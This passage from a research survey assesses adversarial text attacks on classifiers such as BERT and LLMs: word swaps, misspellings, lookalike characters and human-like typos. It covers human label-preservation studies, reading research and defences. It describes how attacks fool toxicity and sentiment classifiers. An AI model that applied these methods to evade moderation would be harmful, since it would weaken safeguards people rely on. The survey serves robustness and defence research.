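Label preservation in the table is more closely related to where an attack gets its replacements than to how it searches. All four attacks that take near neighbours from word vectors kept the label at least 84% of the time, and no other attack reached 75%. Morris and colleagues explain that TextFooler and the genetic attack on which FGA is based use vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. The result would be surprising with ordinary word vectors, which place antonyms close together.

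Zang and colleagues' learned policy kept labels as often as older searches with the same substitutes, so it should keep them much more often with word vectors than with sememes. XARELLO and Chen and colleagues' RL-ATTACK both take their replacements from BERT, as BAE does, so they probably change the correct label more often than TextFooler does. This is inferred from similar attacks, since none of these readers saw a text from a learned policy.

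Newer word-swapping attacks don't seem to do better. In a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues, volunteers gave altered short extracts from film reviews their original label slightly less often than the average for these nine attacks.

### Sentiment is easier to lose than abuse

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, tested more altered texts than any other study in this group. Their main aim was to build a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks that others could use to train programs to recognise which attack had altered a text. The attacks came from twelve programs and targeted BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on three sentiment tasks and three abuse detection tasks. They also had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5 for sentiment or toxicity. A positive or toxic text kept its label if the median rating was above 3, a negative text if it was below 3, and a neutral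 tweet if it was exactly 3.

By this rule, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The table shows the percentages for the whole sample and for six of the attacks.

| Attack | Climate tweets | SST-2 | IMDB | Abusive tweets | Wikipedia comments | News site comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 48 | 51 | 52 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 48 | 58 | 80 | 87 | 84 | 84 |
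| TextBugger (mostly misspellings) | 54 | 67 | 56 | 79 | 89 | 85 |
| VIPER (lookalike characters) | 53 | 54 | 35 | 82 | 87 | 80 |
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 54 | 43 | 41 | 82 | 74 | 80 |
| PSO (word swaps) | 52 | 52 | 49 | 81 | 73 | 78 |
| BAE (word swaps) | 48 | 31 | 45 | 78 | 79 | 74 |

When people relabelled the texts after the attacks, about 81% of abusive texts but only 51% of sentiment texts kept their label. Abusive comments often contain several insults, so a comment can stay abusive after one is changed. In one Wikipedia comment, attacks changed "moron" to "mBron", "moon" or "cretin", but the comment was still abusive because it also mentioned people "with small or with no brains". The sentiment of a film review can depend on one word, as in a review by a viewer "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole", where BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied". Another attack changed "the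 acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

The abuse test was also easier to pass. Every original comment was toxic, because Asthana and colleagues saw little reason for an attacker to make a harmless comment look abusive. A worker who rated anything rude as toxic would have matched the original label nearly every time. The sentiment tasks included both positive and negative originals, so favouring one label would not have helped.

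The rate of about 50% on sentiment is better than chance. If all five workers chose ratings at random, their median would fall on the correct side of 3 only about 32% of the time, because a median of exactly 3 counts as a lost label for any positive or negative text. Under this rule, a text that has only become vague counts as a loss, just like one whose verdict has reversed. The workers rated only altered texts, so we don't know how many labels they would have "lost" on the originals.

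If we average the published rates, attacks that misspell words or use lookalike characters kept the label more often than attacks that only swap words on all six tasks, by 1 to 11 percentage points. These averages exclude HotFlip, which can do either. The advantage is smaller than one might expect, given that a typo leaves the intended word in place. Perhaps some misspellings made the texts hard to read. Some also produce another real word, such as "moon".

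### TextFooler at 41% and at 93%

Four of these studies measured how often TextFooler's texts keep their sentiment, and they got very different results.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to label short Yelp reviews altered by three attacks as positive, negative or "cannot tell". The sample had 50 texts per attack at each of two strengths. With the stronger settings, workers chose the original sentiment 69% of the time for TextFooler, 57% for HotFlip and 33% for TYC, which adds noise to word vectors and then looks for the nearest real words. For unaltered reviews, they chose the official label 86% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that all three attacks partly "cheat" by changing the sentiment.

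Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues found a much higher rate for TextFooler in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021). They attacked a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews and had people rate the sentiment of the resulting reviews from 1 to 5.

| Test | Texts | Answers | TextFooler's label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | IMDB reviews | 1 to 5, mean | 93% |
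| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | positive or negative | 86% |
| Xu and colleagues | Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens | positive, negative or cannot tell | 69% |
| Asthana and colleagues | SST-2 | 1 to 5, median | 43% |
| Asthana and colleagues | IMDB reviews | 1 to 5, median | 41% |

Part of the spread comes from the answers workers were allowed to give. Xu and colleagues let workers answer "cannot tell", and they did so for 10% of the reviews altered by TextFooler. Some of those answers would have matched the original label if the workers had had to pick one.

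The two IMDB results are much harder to reconcile. Mozes and colleagues left out texts with a mean rating of exactly 3, while Asthana and colleagues counted them as losses, but this difference doesn't explain the gap. Mozes and colleagues left out only 80 of nearly 1,200 texts. If TextFooler had a proportional share of those 80, counting them as losses would lower its rate only to about 87%. Chance can't explain the gap either, although Asthana and colleagues' figure comes from about 45 reviews and has a margin of error of 14 points.

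The classifiers also differed, but that difference should have raised the lower figure. Asthana and colleagues' IMDB classifiers read only the first 128 tokens of a review, and the average review has 231 words. An attack had no reason to change the text after that point, so the workers should still have been able to read much of the reviewer's original opinion.

The raters are the most likely remaining explanation. Mozes and colleagues checked theirs on unaltered reviews and found a correlation of 0.89 between the ratings and the official labels. Asthana and colleagues describe no such check. Each of their workers rated about 15 IMDB reviews, the same number the researchers sampled for each combination of attack and classifier. The same five people may therefore have rated a whole batch, and a few careless workers could have lowered the result for one attack. This would help explain why VIPER,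 which only replaces letters with lookalikes, kept 35% of labels on IMDB while DeepWordBug kept 80%.

Still, more than one study has reported a low figure for TextFooler. *AdvExpander* (2020), which introduced a rival attack, found that people were only 71.5% accurate on pairs of questions that TextFooler had altered. In one pair, "mechanical engineer" had become "mechanised engineer".

The Yelp test also shows that workers' answers aren't always consistent. A good paraphrase should keep the original sentiment, but workers called 74% of TextFooler's texts good paraphrases when only 69% kept their sentiment. They called 81% of HotFlip's texts bad paraphrases, but 57% kept their sentiment.

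### When people write the attacks

Low label preservation could mean that the automatic attacks are crude and a person would do better. Mozes and colleagues tested this by having 43 crowd workers attack the same 170 IMDB reviews by hand. The workers could only replace words, and they were asked to keep each review's meaning and grammar intact. The interface showed them how each change affected the classifier's confidence and coloured the words that mattered most to the classifier.

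| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Of those, kept sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The query counts cover only successful attacks that kept the sentiment, and the count for people leaves out the queries that coloured the words.

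People fooled the classifier on about half the reviews, but independent raters judged that only 58% of those edits kept the original sentiment. People produced a valid adversarial example for about 28% of the reviews, compared with roughly 92% for TextFooler. When people failed to fool the classifier, their edits kept the sentiment 90% of the time. This suggests that they often succeeded by breaking the rules and changing what the review said. Without the rules, the same workers had fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews.

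People may still be able to write valid attacks. Participants submitted about 11 versions of a review before succeeding, while TextFooler used hundreds, more than most people would have the patience to try. Participants also had to replace words one for one, without rephrasing. Mozes and colleagues suggest that this restriction may be unrealistic even for people, and that attacks on whole phrases might make valid examples easier to find.

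In a long film review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in the phrase "one of the dullest movies", and the classifier switched its label to positive. The raters still gave the altered review an average of 1.0, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the review was scathing.

### From one swap to a whole text

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether single word swaps preserved meaning. Two of the researchers, Meng and Wattenhofer, had earlier asked people to label whole texts from their own attack. In the 2021 study, some workers saw pairs of words from attacks on AG's News and Yelp and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that replacing one with the other would in general preserve a sentence's meaning. Others saw swaps with some of the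 surrounding text and the changed word highlighted. A rating of 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Word pair alone: average | Word pair alone: above 5 | In context: average | In context: above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS did almost as well as TextFooler on isolated pairs but much worse in context. It takes synonyms from WordNet, which lists several senses of a word, and a synonym for one sense can be wrong in a particular sentence.

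An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many whole texts would be valid if every swap had to be acceptable. Their formula is

valid share = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the chance that a single swap is acceptable. With q = 0.24 for TextFooler, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. That falls to 5.8% for two swaps, 1.4% for three and less than 0.1% for five. Averaged over the real attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's texts would be valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-ATTACK and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

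The calculation treats swaps in the same text as independent. If good swaps tend to occur together, perhaps because some texts contain many words with close synonyms, more texts will be valid than it estimates. At the extreme, if the swaps in each text were all good or all bad, 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid.

Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous. They expect readers to become less willing to accept a text as changes accumulate, which is plausible. They also point out that most of these attacks choose the last swap to keep the sentence as similar as possible, but this seems to weaken their argument. Texts with one swap contribute most of the valid share, and because that swap is also the last, it should be better than average.

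The larger objection is that changing a text's meaning often doesn't change its label. So TextFooler could preserve the meaning of 4% of its texts by this standard while people still give the correct label to 86% of its short reviews.

The wording of the question also affects how strict people are. Hauser and colleagues highlighted each change because they think workers overlook small differences when comparing two long documents. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning about this and rejected workers who failed test pairs such as "help" and "hindrance".

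### Setting a filter by human ratings

An attack could use a stricter automatic filter if people reject most of its swaps, and Morris and colleagues tried this with TextFooler. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70.

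They then looked for the similarity scores at which people would agree on average. These were 0.90 for the vectors of the two words, compared with the 0.5 that TextFooler normally requires, and 0.98 for the vectors of the two sentences. They added both thresholds and a grammar checker to TextFooler and attacked BERT again.

| Measure | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, ordinary TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
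| Meaning rating, strict filter | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, ordinary TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, strict filter | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, and by about as much on two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The changes also became harder to notice. On Rotten Tomatoes, people told altered texts from real ones with 69.2% accuracy before and 58.8% after, where guessing would give 50%.

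The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised the rate by only about one point.

Hauser and colleagues reply that these thresholds are too strict. A threshold based on the average rating discards some swaps that people accepted, and their own workers accepted some that scored below it. The success rates under the strict filter therefore probably understate how many texts have a valid adversarial example. One example that passed the filter changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", after which BERT labelled the advice positive.

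Hauser and colleagues also found that part of TextFooler's success came from a flaw in its sentence check. The check compares each new version with the previous one, so a text can move far from the original in small steps. When they compared every version with the original and kept the same thresholds, success fell from 85% to 25% on AG's News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. With thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, still looser than those of Morris and colleagues, success was 7.5% on AG's News and 11.1% on Yelp.

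People can also do the filtering, but this limits the size of a collection. Asthana and colleagues contrast their 1.5 million automatic attacks with *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), which used 14 attack methods on a standard set of language tasks and contains only about 5,000 human-verified attacks.

A better search hardly helps once the filter is strict. When Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's simple search with a genetic search and kept the strict filter, the attack's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the genetic search used more than 160 times as many queries. A learned policy that chose from the same substitutes would probably gain little too, because the filter leaves so few swaps that fool the classifier. A paraphraser can rewrite a sentence in many more ways, and Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that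 met the same standard.

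## What reading experiments say about misspelt text

In Asthana and colleagues' relabelling test, people gave misspelt text its original label only somewhat more often than they did text with swapped words. Research on reading helps explain why the difference wasn't larger. Some misspellings are much harder to read than others, and attacks often use the harder kinds.

### The "Cambridge" claim

In September 2003, a text spread online claiming that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are", as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Its unknown author credited the finding to Cambridge University. Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such work there. He later learned that the idea came from Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word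 Recognition*.

Rawlinson ran about 16 experiments with adults and children. He scrambled the letters of words but kept some in place, such as the first two and the last two. In other versions he replaced the remaining letters with x's, reversed their order or substituted vowels. He concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position, so they can recognise a word from enough of its letters even in the wrong order. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, he wrote that scrambling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. Rawlinson's summary of his thesis gives few other results, and he never published the main findings.

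The online claim that scrambled words stay readable if their first and last letters stay in place is overstated. Davis shows this with "magltheuansr", which keeps the first and last letters of "manslaughter" but is very hard to read. The famous scrambled text is easy to read partly because its short words hardly change and its scrambled words never form other words.

### Moved letters and replaced letters

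Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much moving letters within words hinders reading. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the altered sentences, the researchers swapped neighbouring letters in every content word of more than four letters, which affected about 40% of all words.

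The students read normal sentences at 255 words per minute. Their speed fell to 227 when letters were swapped in the middle of words (down 11%, though the researchers report 12%), 189 when they were swapped at the end (down 26%) and 163 when they were swapped at the start (down 36%). The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. *Eye movements when reading transposed text* (White, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) also found that swapped letters disrupted reading.

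Besides swapping neighbouring letters, many attacks replace letters, even the first letter of a word, as when ReinforceBug changes "clearly" to "glearly". Rayner and colleagues summarise a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser on replaced letters, which is closer to these edits. The table compares the two experiments, with reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text.

| Position in the word | Letters swapped | Replaced by similar-looking letters | Replaced by dissimilar letters |
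|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1.12 ("probelm") | 2 ("pncblem") | 3 ("prkylem") |
| End | 1.35 ("problme") | 2 ("problnc") | 3 ("problky") |
| Start | 1.56 ("rpoblem") | 2.5 ("qroblem") | 4 ("fyoblem") |

Comprehension also suffered with every kind of replacement except similar-looking letters in the middle of words. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of a typical attack, since most of these examples replace two letters and attacks often change only one per word. The 1975 experiment may also have altered a larger share of the words than a typical attack does.

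A single misspelt word harms comprehension much less. In *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*, people reading in their second language answered 93.8% of comprehension questions correctly. That average includes sentences whose target word was intact, had swapped letters or had substituted letters.

A word also seems to stay more recognisable when two of its letters are swapped than when they are replaced. Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, had people in a simulated car decide whether the text on a road sign was a real word. Participants found "Hihgway" harder to reject than "Hifpway", presumably because it still looked like "Highway".

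There is less evidence on missing letters. Rawlinson replaced letters with x's, which kept each word the same length, but an attack that deletes a letter shortens the word.

### Why reading speed doesn't settle the label

Reading times and comprehension scores are not enough to establish whether people still read the same label. A reader can take twice as long over a review and still know that the reviewer hated the film. Someone may also understand nearly every word of a short review but miss the one that shows the reviewer's opinion, which is often the word an attack changes. Rayner and colleagues altered all the longer content words, whereas DeepWordBug starts with the words that matter most to the classifier. If these words also matter most to people, misunderstanding a few of them could keep readers from recognising an attacked review's label more often than the reading experiments suggest.

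Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, directly tested whether people still read the same label. Their attack makes one or two edits to a short film review. Each edit swaps two neighbouring letters, drops a letter, adds one or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard. Citing Rawlinson, they edited only the inner letters of words with at least four letters. That restriction is sensible, but Rawlinson's main finding was about moved letters, whereas dropping, adding or replacing a letter changes which letters a word contains.

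Readers found the original sentiment in 48 of 50 misspelt reviews that had fooled the classifier, and in 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. The misspellings therefore changed the sentiment readers saw in at most a small share of reviews. With only 50 reviews, the true rate for misspelt texts could plausibly be from about 86% to 99%. Pruthi and colleagues don't say who the readers were or how many judged each review.

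This is far above the 58% that Asthana and colleagues found for DeepWordBug on film review sentences from the same source. DeepWordBug can misspell many words in a sentence, which probably explains part of the difference. Asthana's stricter scoring may explain some of the rest.

### One letter against BERT

The same small edits greatly reduced classifiers' accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues tried the permitted edits one at a time until one changed the classifier's label, and made a second edit if none did.

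| Classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network reading words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Recurrent network reading letters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The letter-based network lost a larger share of its accuracy than the word-based one. Gao and colleagues found the opposite with DeepWordBug, possibly because the two attacks search differently. Pruthi's attack tries every misspelling of a word, while DeepWordBug tries only one. Trying more gains nothing against a word-based network, because nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" becomes the same unknown word. Each misspelling is a different input to a letter-based network, and also to BERT, which splits unfamiliar words into pieces.

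Swapped letters, the edit that people read most easily, also lowered BERT's accuracy the least. With one edit, accuracy fell to 64.1% for swaps, 59.2% for dropped letters, 54.3% for keyboard slips and 46.2% for added letters. An attack that selects edits only by their effect on the classifier will therefore tend to avoid swaps, the kind with the best evidence of readability.

### Correcting the spelling first

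Pruthi and colleagues defended the classifiers by placing a word recogniser in front of them. For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so "problem" and "porbelm" produce the same input. The team trained it on misspelt film reviews to predict each intended word from this input and the surrounding sentence.

The recogniser has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. It can leave an unrecognised word unchanged, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a". Using the second recogniser produced the fewest wrong words, 6.9% compared with 10.6% for the neutral word. But the neutral word protected BERT better against one-edit attacks, restoring its accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 73.0% for the second recogniser and 68.0% for leaving words unchanged.

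Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They make every possible misspelling of a word, count how many different inputs reach the classifier after correction, and divide by the number of misspellings. Suppose "beautiful" has 40 misspellings and the recogniser corrects all but ten. If it passes those ten on unchanged, the classifier can receive 11 different inputs, for a sensitivity of 11/40, or 27.5%. If it replaces all ten with "a", the classifier can receive only two, so the sensitivity falls to 5% and the attacker has one wrong input to try instead of ten.

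The defence recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that BERT lost to one edit, and swaps no longer had any effect. Training BERT on attacked reviews, a more common defence, raised its accuracy under attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%. Without an attack, the recogniser with the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy by two percentage points. Accuracy fell by five points on a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, because the recogniser altered some correctly spelt names.

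### Characters that only look the same

An attacker can also replace letters with symbols that look similar, as in "!d10t". Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built the VIPER attack, which does this at random. They asked six university employees and students with native or near-native English to type out what they thought the original sentences were. With up to 80% of the characters replaced, the participants got at least 93% of the characters right on average.

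People guess whole words, so the wrong characters were probably concentrated in fewer words than if they had been spread evenly. An even spread would have put an error in about 30% of five-letter words. When the only change was an accent above or below a letter, the annotators recovered 75% of sentences exactly. They copied only 72.5% of unaltered sentences exactly, because people also make mistakes when copying.

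People's ability to recover the original words is better evidence about the label than their reading speed, because someone who can type out the original review can also judge it. But Eger and colleagues didn't ask for labels, and their annotators had a reason to work out every word. An ordinary reader may give up on a long text full of odd symbols, which could be another reason why Asthana's workers so rarely gave the original label to IMDB reviews that VIPER had altered.

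Replacing one character in ten lowered a classifier's toxicity score for 24.1% of toxic comments. When the changes were only accents, Eger and colleagues found a simple defence. They replaced each unusual character with the standard one that looked most like it, which almost restored the performance of the systems they tested.

### Misspellings that people already use

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents ANTHRO, an attack that uses misspellings people have written instead of invented ones. It draws on more than 600,000 variants from online comments, search queries and similar texts, and matches words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters, such as "republican" and "republikan".

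One study measured how natural different attacks look by generating misspellings of five common insults and counting those that at least 50 Reddit commenters had used. The share was 82.4% for ANTHRO, 51.6% for TextBugger, 3.2% for VIPER and zero for DeepWordBug. The version of DeepWordBug tested relies on lookalike characters, so the zero may not apply to the swaps and deletions that Gao and colleagues described.

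Crowd workers and professional annotators saw an original toxic comment with two altered versions, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger. They more often judged ANTHRO's version closer in meaning to the original and more likely to have been written by a person. When explaining what looked human, they preferred "faiilure" to "faioure" and "dummb" to "dub". Readers apparently accept a misspelling more easily if it keeps the sound of the word or they have seen it before. But the raters only compared the two versions, so we can't tell from this result how often either method's versions kept their label.

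ANTHRO's readable misspellings were no easier for a spelling corrector to fix than TextBugger's. After filters had removed accents and lookalike characters, both attacks succeeded on about 81% of texts, averaged over BERT and RoBERTa. Adding NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector, lowered TextBugger's rate to 66% but ANTHRO's only to 74%. People invent new variants by repeating letters, as in "diiirty", and the attack needs only one that the corrector misses. ANTHRO also succeeded against Google's commercial sentiment service on 80% of texts.

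Le and colleagues also tried a classifier that uses only the sound of words. It cut ANTHRO's success rate on toxic comments from 72% to 14%. When the attack could also use TextBugger's misspellings, the rate rose to 86%.

### When the typo is another word

Misspellings are most likely to change the label readers assign when they produce another real word. Davis notes that words such as "salt" and "slat" are harder to read because swapping the middle letters turns one into the other.

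Because K is next to L on the keyboard, one slip can turn the review "A silly thriller" into "A silky thriller". Pruthi and colleagues' rules would allow this edit, since it changes a single inner letter. If the classifier changes its label from negative to positive, the attack counts as a success.

A reader weighs how well each word fits against how often writers mistype one as the other. Suppose readers expect "silly" before "thriller" ten times as often as "silky", and writers type "silky" for "silly" once in a thousand times (both figures are invented). The odds that the writer meant "silly" are then 10 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 100. Nearly every reader will assume the writer meant "silky" and probably call the review positive, so the classifier's new label is right.

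But suppose "garbage" is 20,000 times as likely as "garage" in the sentence "This film is garage". The same error rate then gives odds of 20 to 1 that the writer meant "garbage", so the reader corrects the typo and still reads the sentence as negative.

More misspellings could help the reader. In a review full of typos, a reader might put the chance of this slip at one in 20. That would raise the odds for "silly" to 1 to 2, and a third of readers might recover the word.

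Random misspellings rarely match real words, as Gao and colleagues argued. But an attack keeps the edits that change the classifier's label, and a typo that turns criticism into praise is especially likely to change it. A basic spelling checker won't catch a typo like "silky", which is a correctly spelt word. The 48 reviews out of 50 suggest that such cases are uncommon when an attack makes only one or two edits.

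### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer language models handle misspellings better than one might expect from these figures for BERT. *Word Form Matters (2025)* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed heavily scrambled words. But typos still make current models somewhat less accurate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, misspelt one word in ten at random. In their task closest to classification, models answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. On this task, keyboard slips lowered the accuracy of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 7 to 12 percentage points, and swapped letters lowered it by 5 to 9. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on this task and three reasoning tasks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard slips and to 85.8% with swaps. When it reasoned at length, the loss from keyboard slips grew to nearly 15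 points.

Other tests of labelling found mixed effects:

- *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors (2025)* reports that Qwen models lost almost nothing on natural language inference at a typo rate of 10%. OLMo models lost less than ten points even at 70%.
- Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, used real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history. Nine models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average over three tasks, one of which was recognising what a user wants.
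- *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification (2026)* covers that last task with 41 models. Typos did more damage than lowercase text, missing punctuation or swapped words. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2-7B, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors (2025)*, larger models kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated, but still lost some. Zhu and colleagues found that neither running a spelling checker nor asking the model to repair the text consistently restored accuracy on their tasks.

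The weakness therefore persists, though these losses are much smaller than BERT's drop from 90.3% to 45.8%. Part of the difference arises because these studies all used random or naturally occurring typos, while Pruthi's attack searched for one that would change the label. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run such a search against a current language model that labels film reviews or news items, so nobody knows how far its accuracy would fall.
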